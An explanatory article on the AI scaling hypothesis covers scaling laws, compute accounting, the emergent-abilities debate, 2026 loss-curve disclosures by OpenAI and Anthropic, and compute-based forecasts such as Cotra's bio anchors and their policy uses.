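# How belief in the scaling hypothesis shaped AI risk forecasting and policy

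## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the belief that known kinds of AI model will keep becoming broadly more capable as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. It took its modern form in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than GPT-2. Gwern Branwen (2020) gave the idea its classic statement in *The scaling hypothesis*, which holds that intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. The belief has since shaped forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and arguments about whether a pause in development would backfire. It also underlies laws based on counts of computing operations, controls on chip exports, and the attention that policymakers give to a handful of companies.

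### How developers train and run a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

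Pretraining loss measures a model's prediction error on text it has not seen. At each position in the text, researchers take the probability p that the model assigned to the actual next token and compute −ln p, then average the results. A model that always assigns the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

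In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, developers set the model tasks and reward good answers or completed work. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. He also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Two products built on the same pretrained model can therefore have the same pretraining loss but differ greatly in what they can do.

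Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and people put the model to use. Engineers call this inference.

Both training and inference consume compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The count is a total, like the distance a car has covered, and not a speed. Training compute is the number of FLOP that go into training a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

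training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that started the modern literature, derives training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. Passing a token forward through the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Passing back through the network to find each parameter's share of the error takes about twice as many, so each token requires about six operations per parameter in total. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

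That is a realistic size. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Inference compute is the computation that a trained model uses each time it runs. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for every token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token for the model above. An answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses a thousand times as much compute as one that takes ten. A single run uses very little compute compared with training, but the total grows with use. By the same arithmetic, total inference compute exceeds pretraining compute once users have run three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, which here means 45 trillion.

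Training compute has no agreed definition. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out trial runs and all later training, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts later stages too. The rule of six also leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and plotted the loss of each. With both axes marked in powers of ten, the points fell close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, and a scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind. Its main practical use, as the researcher Lilian Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, is to divide a compute budget between model size and data.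 For compute, the 2020 formula was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant that depends on details such as how the developers cut text into tokens. The formula assumes enough data and the best model size for each budget.

The exponent is very small. Multiplying C by ten lowers the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89), and multiplying it by a hundred lowers the loss by 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, which is why Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Still, modest falls in loss matter. A model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. An 11% cut in loss lowers that number to about 14.5, a reduction of more than a quarter.

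Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers shrink over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the adjustments had become small. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules, and so made extra data look less useful.

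Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP by the rule of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
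| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Worked example | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 150 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The worked example uses far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, as developers now do on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer has slightly higher loss but takes less compute each time someone runs it.

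The 2022 paper also changed the formula itself:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. E represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, so scale shrinks only the other two terms. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no term like E, though they wrote that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

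According to the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), researchers have since fitted separate laws for other model designs and other kinds of data, including images and machine translation. These results establish less than people often assume. According to the engineering essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), clear laws exist only for loss on a fixed mix of training data, as model size and the amount of that data vary. If the mix changes, the old curve no longer applies. For the same reason, the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are not scaling laws. They plot loss against calendar time and combine the effects of compute, data and method.

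### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training compute because its developers knew a better way to use it. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that achieve the same ability with less compute. The research group Epoch AI uses the term software efficiency for much the same thing.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since some base year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the example of new methods that halve the compute needed for a given performance each year, which would double effective compute annually even if nobody bought more chips. Forethought's essay, using Epoch AI's estimates from the early 2020s, has physical compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold, which together make effective compute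 grow twelvefold a year.

In the 2020 formula, a threefold gain in efficiency lowers loss by about 5%, the same as using three times as many chips. The exponent stays at 0.05, so each further 5% reduction requires another threefold increase in efficiency or chips.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better pretraining methods doubled effective compute about every eight months, treating progress as a function of time. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from growth in compute budgets, and that the estimates depend heavily on the amount of compute and the reference point a researcher chooses. If so, a laboratory with few chips would not get the full saving in compute by adopting the new methods.

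### Four claims in one hypothesis

People who say they believe in scaling may have any of four claims in mind.

- The loss claim: prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows.
- The capability claim: lower prediction error brings broadly greater ability, both useful and dangerous.
- The compute claim: the amount of compute, more than new ideas, decides who leads and when abilities arrive.
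- The growth claim: money, chips, power and data will allow compute to keep growing fast for years.

Scaling laws are direct evidence only for the claim about loss. Even Branwen's essay, written during the initial excitement over GPT-3, leaves open how useful each further drop in loss would be in the real world.

One can accept the claim about loss and still doubt the claim about capability, as the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) did in *larger language models may disappoint you*. nost agreed that loss would keep falling with more compute and data, perhaps all the way to the floor set by the text itself. nost also agreed that a perfect predictor of text would need a large fraction of human abilities, since the text includes textbooks and expert arguments, but questioned how much capability each drop in loss would bring. The loss curve matters a great deal if ten times the compute brings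 a noticeable gain in intelligence, but hardly at all if the abilities people care about appear only in the last sliver of loss above the floor. nost pointed out that GPT-3, given a few worked examples of a task, mostly did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task, which suggested that scale might only be making existing abilities easier to reach.

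nost expected larger models to be useful but no smarter than GPT-2 in any real sense, and had already withdrawn part of the argument when the post appeared. That expectation has failed badly. Its failure does not fully confirm the capability claim, though, because the models that overtook it also had reinforcement learning and much better training data. Cleaner evidence comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study at Apple that held the data mix and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Accuracy on twelve standard tests then followed a simple curve in training compute, and the curve predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average. These were small models and familiar tests. The result supports a link between compute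 and ability, but it can't establish one for the rare and dangerous skills that worry policymakers.

One can also accept both of those claims and doubt the compute claim. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* comes close to this position. It firmly maintains that scaling works, but credits much of recent progress to training data that resembles the tasks people want done, and argues that this is why some tiny models now outperform much larger ones from a few years ago. On that view, a rival with fewer chips and better data could lead. The findings in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* weigh against this, since they suggest that good ideas most benefit those who already have the compute.

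The growth claim is about economics and engineering, and someone can reject it while accepting the hypothesis's other claims. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser predicted that the growth trend in training compute would break well before 2026, mainly because of cost. Pistillo and colleagues, who cite them, list other possible limits, including chip supply and the difficulty of running so many processors in parallel. They also report that the compute behind leading models was still growing four- to fivefold a year in May 2024.

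More recent figures show no general halt in growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. These figures are weaker evidence that individual training runs are growing, because companies also use compute for other things, such as experiments and serving customers. Much of Anthropic's compute must go to such uses, since most of its 2026 models were still trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

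### Which policy ideas need which claims

- Forecasts that date the arrival of advanced AI from compute need all four. The growth claim supplies the future compute, the compute claim ties the date to it, and the loss and capability claims convert it into ability.
- The overhang argument says that a pause would let unused chips or methods pile up, ready for a sudden jump once someone uses them. In its hardware version it needs the loss, capability and compute claims, plus one part of the growth claim: chip stocks must keep growing while training is on hold.
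- Compute thresholds, the levels of training compute above which legal duties apply, need the loss and capability claims. They need the compute claim only in a weak form, in which better methods do not quickly bring dangerous models under the line. They could survive a failure of the growth claim.
- Export controls on chips lean hardest on the compute claim, since a shortage of chips holds a country back only if ideas cannot make up for it. They also need the capability claim, or the lead they protect would be worth little, and the growth claim, or a fixed stock of older chips would eventually be enough.
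- A focus on a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, needs the compute and growth claims. Without a large and rising bill for compute, many more companies could join them.

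## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

A company planning a large training run can estimate the finished model's loss in advance, but not everything the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, bases an argument about governance on this gap. The paper argues that scaling laws lower the financial risk of a large run, because investors know the money will buy a better predictor of text and expect a better predictor to be useful for something. But scaling laws don't predict when specific abilities will appear. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Regulators therefore have to deal with companies that have good reason to build the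 next model but can't list its abilities beforehand.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss more reliably than its abilities. Predictable loss makes more companies willing to gamble on a large training run, but because abilities are harder to predict, a regulator cannot act on the training plan alone.

Loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump because loss is an average over many kinds of prediction. The OpenAI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in a talk, *Intuitions on language models* (2024), that training on next-word prediction amounts to learning a vast number of tasks at once. Predicting the next word may take grammar in one sentence, a fact in another and arithmetic in a third. Suppose that arithmetic decides one token in ten thousand. A model that suddenly mastered arithmetic, cutting its loss on those tokens from 3 to zero, would lower its average loss by only 0.0003, which is too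 little to notice on a graph.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) helped start an argument about sudden jumps in model performance. In it, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks on which models scored near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it, and argued that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

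Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. For example, a model might get credit for a 20-step task only if it gets every step right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20. If a tenfold increase in compute then halves the error rate per step from 20% to 10%, the completion rate rises from about 1% to 12%.

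| Relative compute | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second about one. Anyone looking only at those scores would see a useless model family suddenly start working, although the improvement per step was regular. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct one, they found gradual improvement instead of jumps.

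Partial scores can therefore give forecasters warning that pass-or-fail scores hide. For many dangerous tasks, though, the pass-or-fail score is the one that matters to a regulator, because an attacker whose plan fails at step 19 of 20 has not carried out 95% of an attack. Small errors in a forecast of per-step success also multiply over a long task. If a forecaster expects 95% success per step and the model reaches 97.5%, its success on a 100-step task will be about 8% instead of 0.6%, some 13 times the forecast. The formula can also underestimate success, because a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than p^20.

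### Forecasting test scores

Later work has improved the forecasts, but they remain incomplete. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had predicted the model's loss from runs using up to 10,000 times less compute, and its success on a set of coding problems from runs using up to 1,000 times less. It added that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Multiple-choice tests show one reason why. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, whereas the score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong answer. A model that gives the correct answer 30% will choose it if each wrong option gets 10%, but not if one of them gets 40%, though its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how probability moves among the wrong answers, which the loss curve does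 not show.

Researchers long made these forecasts in two stages, predicting loss from compute and then a test score from loss. Any error in the first stage carries into the second. The Apple study described earlier, which fitted scores directly to training compute, extrapolated better than the two-stage method. It also extended its formulas to cover repeated attempts, which can greatly raise the chance of success. The second model in the table completes the task 1.2% of the time, but with 100 independent attempts it would have a probability of about 69% of succeeding at least once. Someone who can recognise a correct result can therefore use inference compute to make up for much of the ability the model did not gain in training.

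### OpenAI's loss curve and the break in 2026

Leading companies mostly kept their models' loss secret until November 2026. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), as a first step towards safety limits based on loss. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 凤凰网 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. Perplexity, which expresses loss as a number of equally likely options, therefore fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the two newest models.

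Most of the fall in loss came at the end. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the multiple at anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

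Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text. thezvi also relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has a total −ln p of 91, its loss per token is 0.91 when it is cut into 100 tokens and 1.01 when it is cut into 90. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve too flat. It could not have produced the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

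A drop in loss may also reflect the choice of test text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the amount of code in the training data among the dull details developers still work on. Adding code would lower loss on OpenAI's codebase even if the model became no better at predicting anything else.

Anthropic's figures make a pure artefact less likely, because they come from a different company and different text. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. That is about 0.020 a year before April 2026 and 0.043 a year after. The second rate relies on the unreleased model, but a doubling fits METR's reading, which Techkoll summarises as a less clear acceleration than OpenAI's.

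If the break is real, it may still have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. The timing is consistent with a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. gw offers this explanation as a default hypothesis against which to judge others.

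A rough calculation supports gw. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 16% below that of GPT-4o, released two and a half years earlier. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.05, a reduction of that size takes about 31 times the effective compute. At the twelvefold annual growth that Forethought estimated for the early 2020s, developers would gain that much in under a year and a half. The exponent comes from web text and may be wrong for code, but on these numbers OpenAI's 2026 models seem to be catching up with the old trend rather than moving ahead of it.

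The evidence for the loss claim is favourable but indirect. Loss is still falling, which counts against the reports of a plateau in 2024 and 2025. But both companies plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell whether the models lie on a smooth curve, or how much of the acceleration came from bigger runs.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

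The figures Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki are a harder test of the capability claim. Kaplan showed loss alongside Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that researchers can compare models over time. 凤凰网 reports both sets of numbers. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company.

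| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

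The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. It rose by more than 10 points across the three Sonnet models in eight months, with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss cannot measure.

The same table contains evidence for the capability claim. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the heavy reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3, and the one with lower loss scored 10 points higher. Among the 2026 Claude models in the table, every fall in loss came with a higher score, but the gain per unit of loss varied. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a further fall of 0.011.

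Progress in capability and in loss also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure, based on a test that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

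In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. The slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while its loss was nearly flat. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning training caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. When OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching break in trend.

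METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's account of the note, models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long run of output tokens. The indices let models write at length before answering, so progress on the second skill can raise scores even if loss doesn't change. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in one skill during some years and in the other during 2026, which would explain the mismatch.

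Based on this evidence, lower loss brings broader ability when later training stays about the same, but loss is a poor guide to which model is more capable when later training differs.

### What a planned training run can tell a regulator

Suppose a company tells a regulator it will train a model with ten times the compute of its last one, using the same methods and data mix. The company's own scaling law should predict the loss closely, and small trial runs should give fairly accurate forecasts for familiar tests on which small models already earn partial scores. A regulator who knows only the number of FLOP cannot predict even the loss, because the loss also depends on how efficiently the company uses that compute.

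A regulator who knows a new model's loss can expect the model to be at least roughly as capable as earlier ones with similar loss. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), describes loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. The lower bound is approximate, since an unreleased Claude model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but scored slightly worse (175.8 versus 177.4). Because loss gives no upper bound, it would not have warned anyone about o3, whose loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

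The plan does not specify which abilities will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk writer quoted by thezvi, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. OpenAI learned only by building the model that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. It forecasts "further transformative capabilities" for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not name any, according to overfeed.news.

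Even the date in that forecast depends on which trend continues. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach the range in about 2.5 to 4 months at the pace since February 2026, but in 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier pace. To assess a particular danger, such as help with a cyberattack, a regulator would have to ask for smaller models' partial scores on that task, then test the new model again after reinforcement learning, with as many attempts and as much reasoning as a determined user could afford.

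## Forecasting the arrival of advanced AI from compute

If AI ability grows with compute at a known rate, a forecaster can date advanced AI by estimating how much compute it will take and when someone will be able to pay for it. Ajeya Cotra tried this in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, in a long draft that readers soon called "bio anchors". It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that many inputs were unsettled and asked people not to share the main charts on social media. The draft became the standard reference anyway. One admiring reader compared it to a climate model, at a time when rival methods did little more than extend a line on a graph.

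### From a brain to a date

Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would take, so Cotra used biology to estimate it. Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has done roughly 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-3 had already taken about a third of that, and Cotra gave this "lifetime anchor" little weight.

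Most of the weight went to estimates of how much compute it would take to train a network as capable as a brain with the methods of 2020. Each estimate multiplies three numbers: the compute the network uses per second of experience, the number of training examples, and the length of each example. That length, called the horizon length, is how long the network must act before it gets a signal about whether it did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be weeks for learning to run a research project. With 10^16 FLOP per second and 22 trillion examples, training takes about 2 × 10^29 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 2 × 10^35 if each lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days.

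| Anchor | What it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network on examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
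| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since they first evolved | 10% |

Cotra's weights on the anchors add up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low, according to Epoch AI's guide to the method.

The other half of the method estimates how much compute a developer could afford. Cotra assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise steeply to about $1 billion by 2025, then more slowly to a ceiling of about 1% of GDP. Better algorithms would halve the required compute about every two and a half years. For each future year, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then is the share of the weighted estimates of required compute that fall below the largest affordable run.

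*Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a compute-based forecast that gave advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These dates were not late for the time. In Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, a method based on how long researchers had already worked on AI without success gave a median date after 2100.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, mainly because she lowered the target. She had first imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon bring the rest. Automating that research might need only short training examples, which favoured the anchors that required less compute. Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much compute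 a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly tenfold, equivalent to about eight years of falling prices at the rate she had assumed. None of these changes came from a new measurement of algorithmic progress.

### A simplified calculation

Suppose transformative AI takes 10^30 FLOP with today's methods and the largest run so far used 10^26. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of 10^4. If physical compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, the wait in years is

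ln(10^4) / ln(g × a)

With physical compute growing fourfold a year, the result depends on efficiency as follows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to 10^30 FLOP | Growth in physical compute by then | Years if the target is 10^34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold | 5.5 | 2,150-fold | 11.1 |
| 1.68-fold | 4.8 | 810-fold | 9.7 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 | 170-fold | 7.4 |

The top row uses Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. The middle row uses the rate that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. Cotra started from that rate and then lowered it. The bottom row uses Epoch AI's later estimate.

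Slow algorithmic progress delays the date and makes the forecast depend more on the growth claim, because someone has to build and power a run 2,150 times larger rather than 170 times larger. An error in the anchors matters less than one might expect, because growth is exponential. Raising the target ten-thousandfold adds 3.7 years in the bottom row.

### Whether the anchors measure anything

In December 2021 Yudkowsky argued that the anchors give no information about how much compute advanced AI would need. He said the arrival date depends on how much compute is available, how well people understand intelligence, and how much compute an AI requires at each level of understanding. In his view, forecasters can graph the available compute but know almost nothing about the compute required, and this ignorance alone is enough to invalidate their predicted dates.

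Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008. Moravec also expected human-level AI at around that time, but it did not arrive. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the mistake with a larger compute estimate, and that human-level AI would be built with a method nobody yet knew how to use.

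Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra had allowed for other routes. He argued that if training a giant network would work, then by the year someone can afford it, people will have built transformative AI either that way or more cheaply. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper limit on the date without having to identify which method will succeed. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and objected that the limit holds only if training a giant network works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would stall not far beyond GPT-3.

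The disagreement depended on the claims about loss and capability, and the record on both mostly favours Cotra. But Karnofsky's reply successfully defends only the method, not the 2052 date. Cotra had written that it was most reasonable to read the output as a rough central estimate, and 2052 now looks much too late for that.

### Which input was wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and of a successor model with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasts assumed that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by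 about 30% as the forecasts assumed. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the underestimate.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened that halving time because researchers might improve faster on narrow tests than on the broad abilities of a transformative system. Later research found that she should have shortened it, because efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple gains.

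Some critics had noticed this weakness in Cotra's model. One of them, nostalgebraist, complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and that its figure for algorithmic progress came from a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered some crucial rates as single values instead of ranges. Ranges would have shown how much the forecast date depended on those rates, and would have raised the probability of early arrival, which was under 10%.

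*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Yudkowsky partly right. The new paradigm he expected has not appeared. But he also reasoned that people would find some way to reach advanced AI before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded early or because they invented something else, and deep learning did succeed early.

Multiplying the corrected inputs, 3.6 and 3.0, treats hardware and algorithms as independent sources of growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the forecast could err in the opposite direction by predicting advanced AI too early.

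### Adding feedback and counting orders of magnitude

Cotra's model took growth rates as outside inputs, so the arrival of capable AI did not speed up later progress. In a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, it did. Davidson modeled "takeoff", which he measured as the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them.

In this model, AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. This raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more of the research. If software does half of a researcher's tasks at almost no cost, the researcher can spend twice as long on the other half. Output then roughly doubles, unless something else, such as compute for experiments, runs short. As AI automates more tasks, researchers have fewer left to do and the gain grows.

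This feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Correcting the growth rates had a larger effect. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached an even earlier date in June 2024 with much simpler arithmetic. His essay series *Situational Awareness* measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, which together made effective compute grow tenfold annually, close to the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's data. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes such as reinforcement learning, tools and more computation per answer that let a model use ability it already has. He compared the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler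 and a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by the end of 2027 could produce systems able to do the job of an AI researcher.

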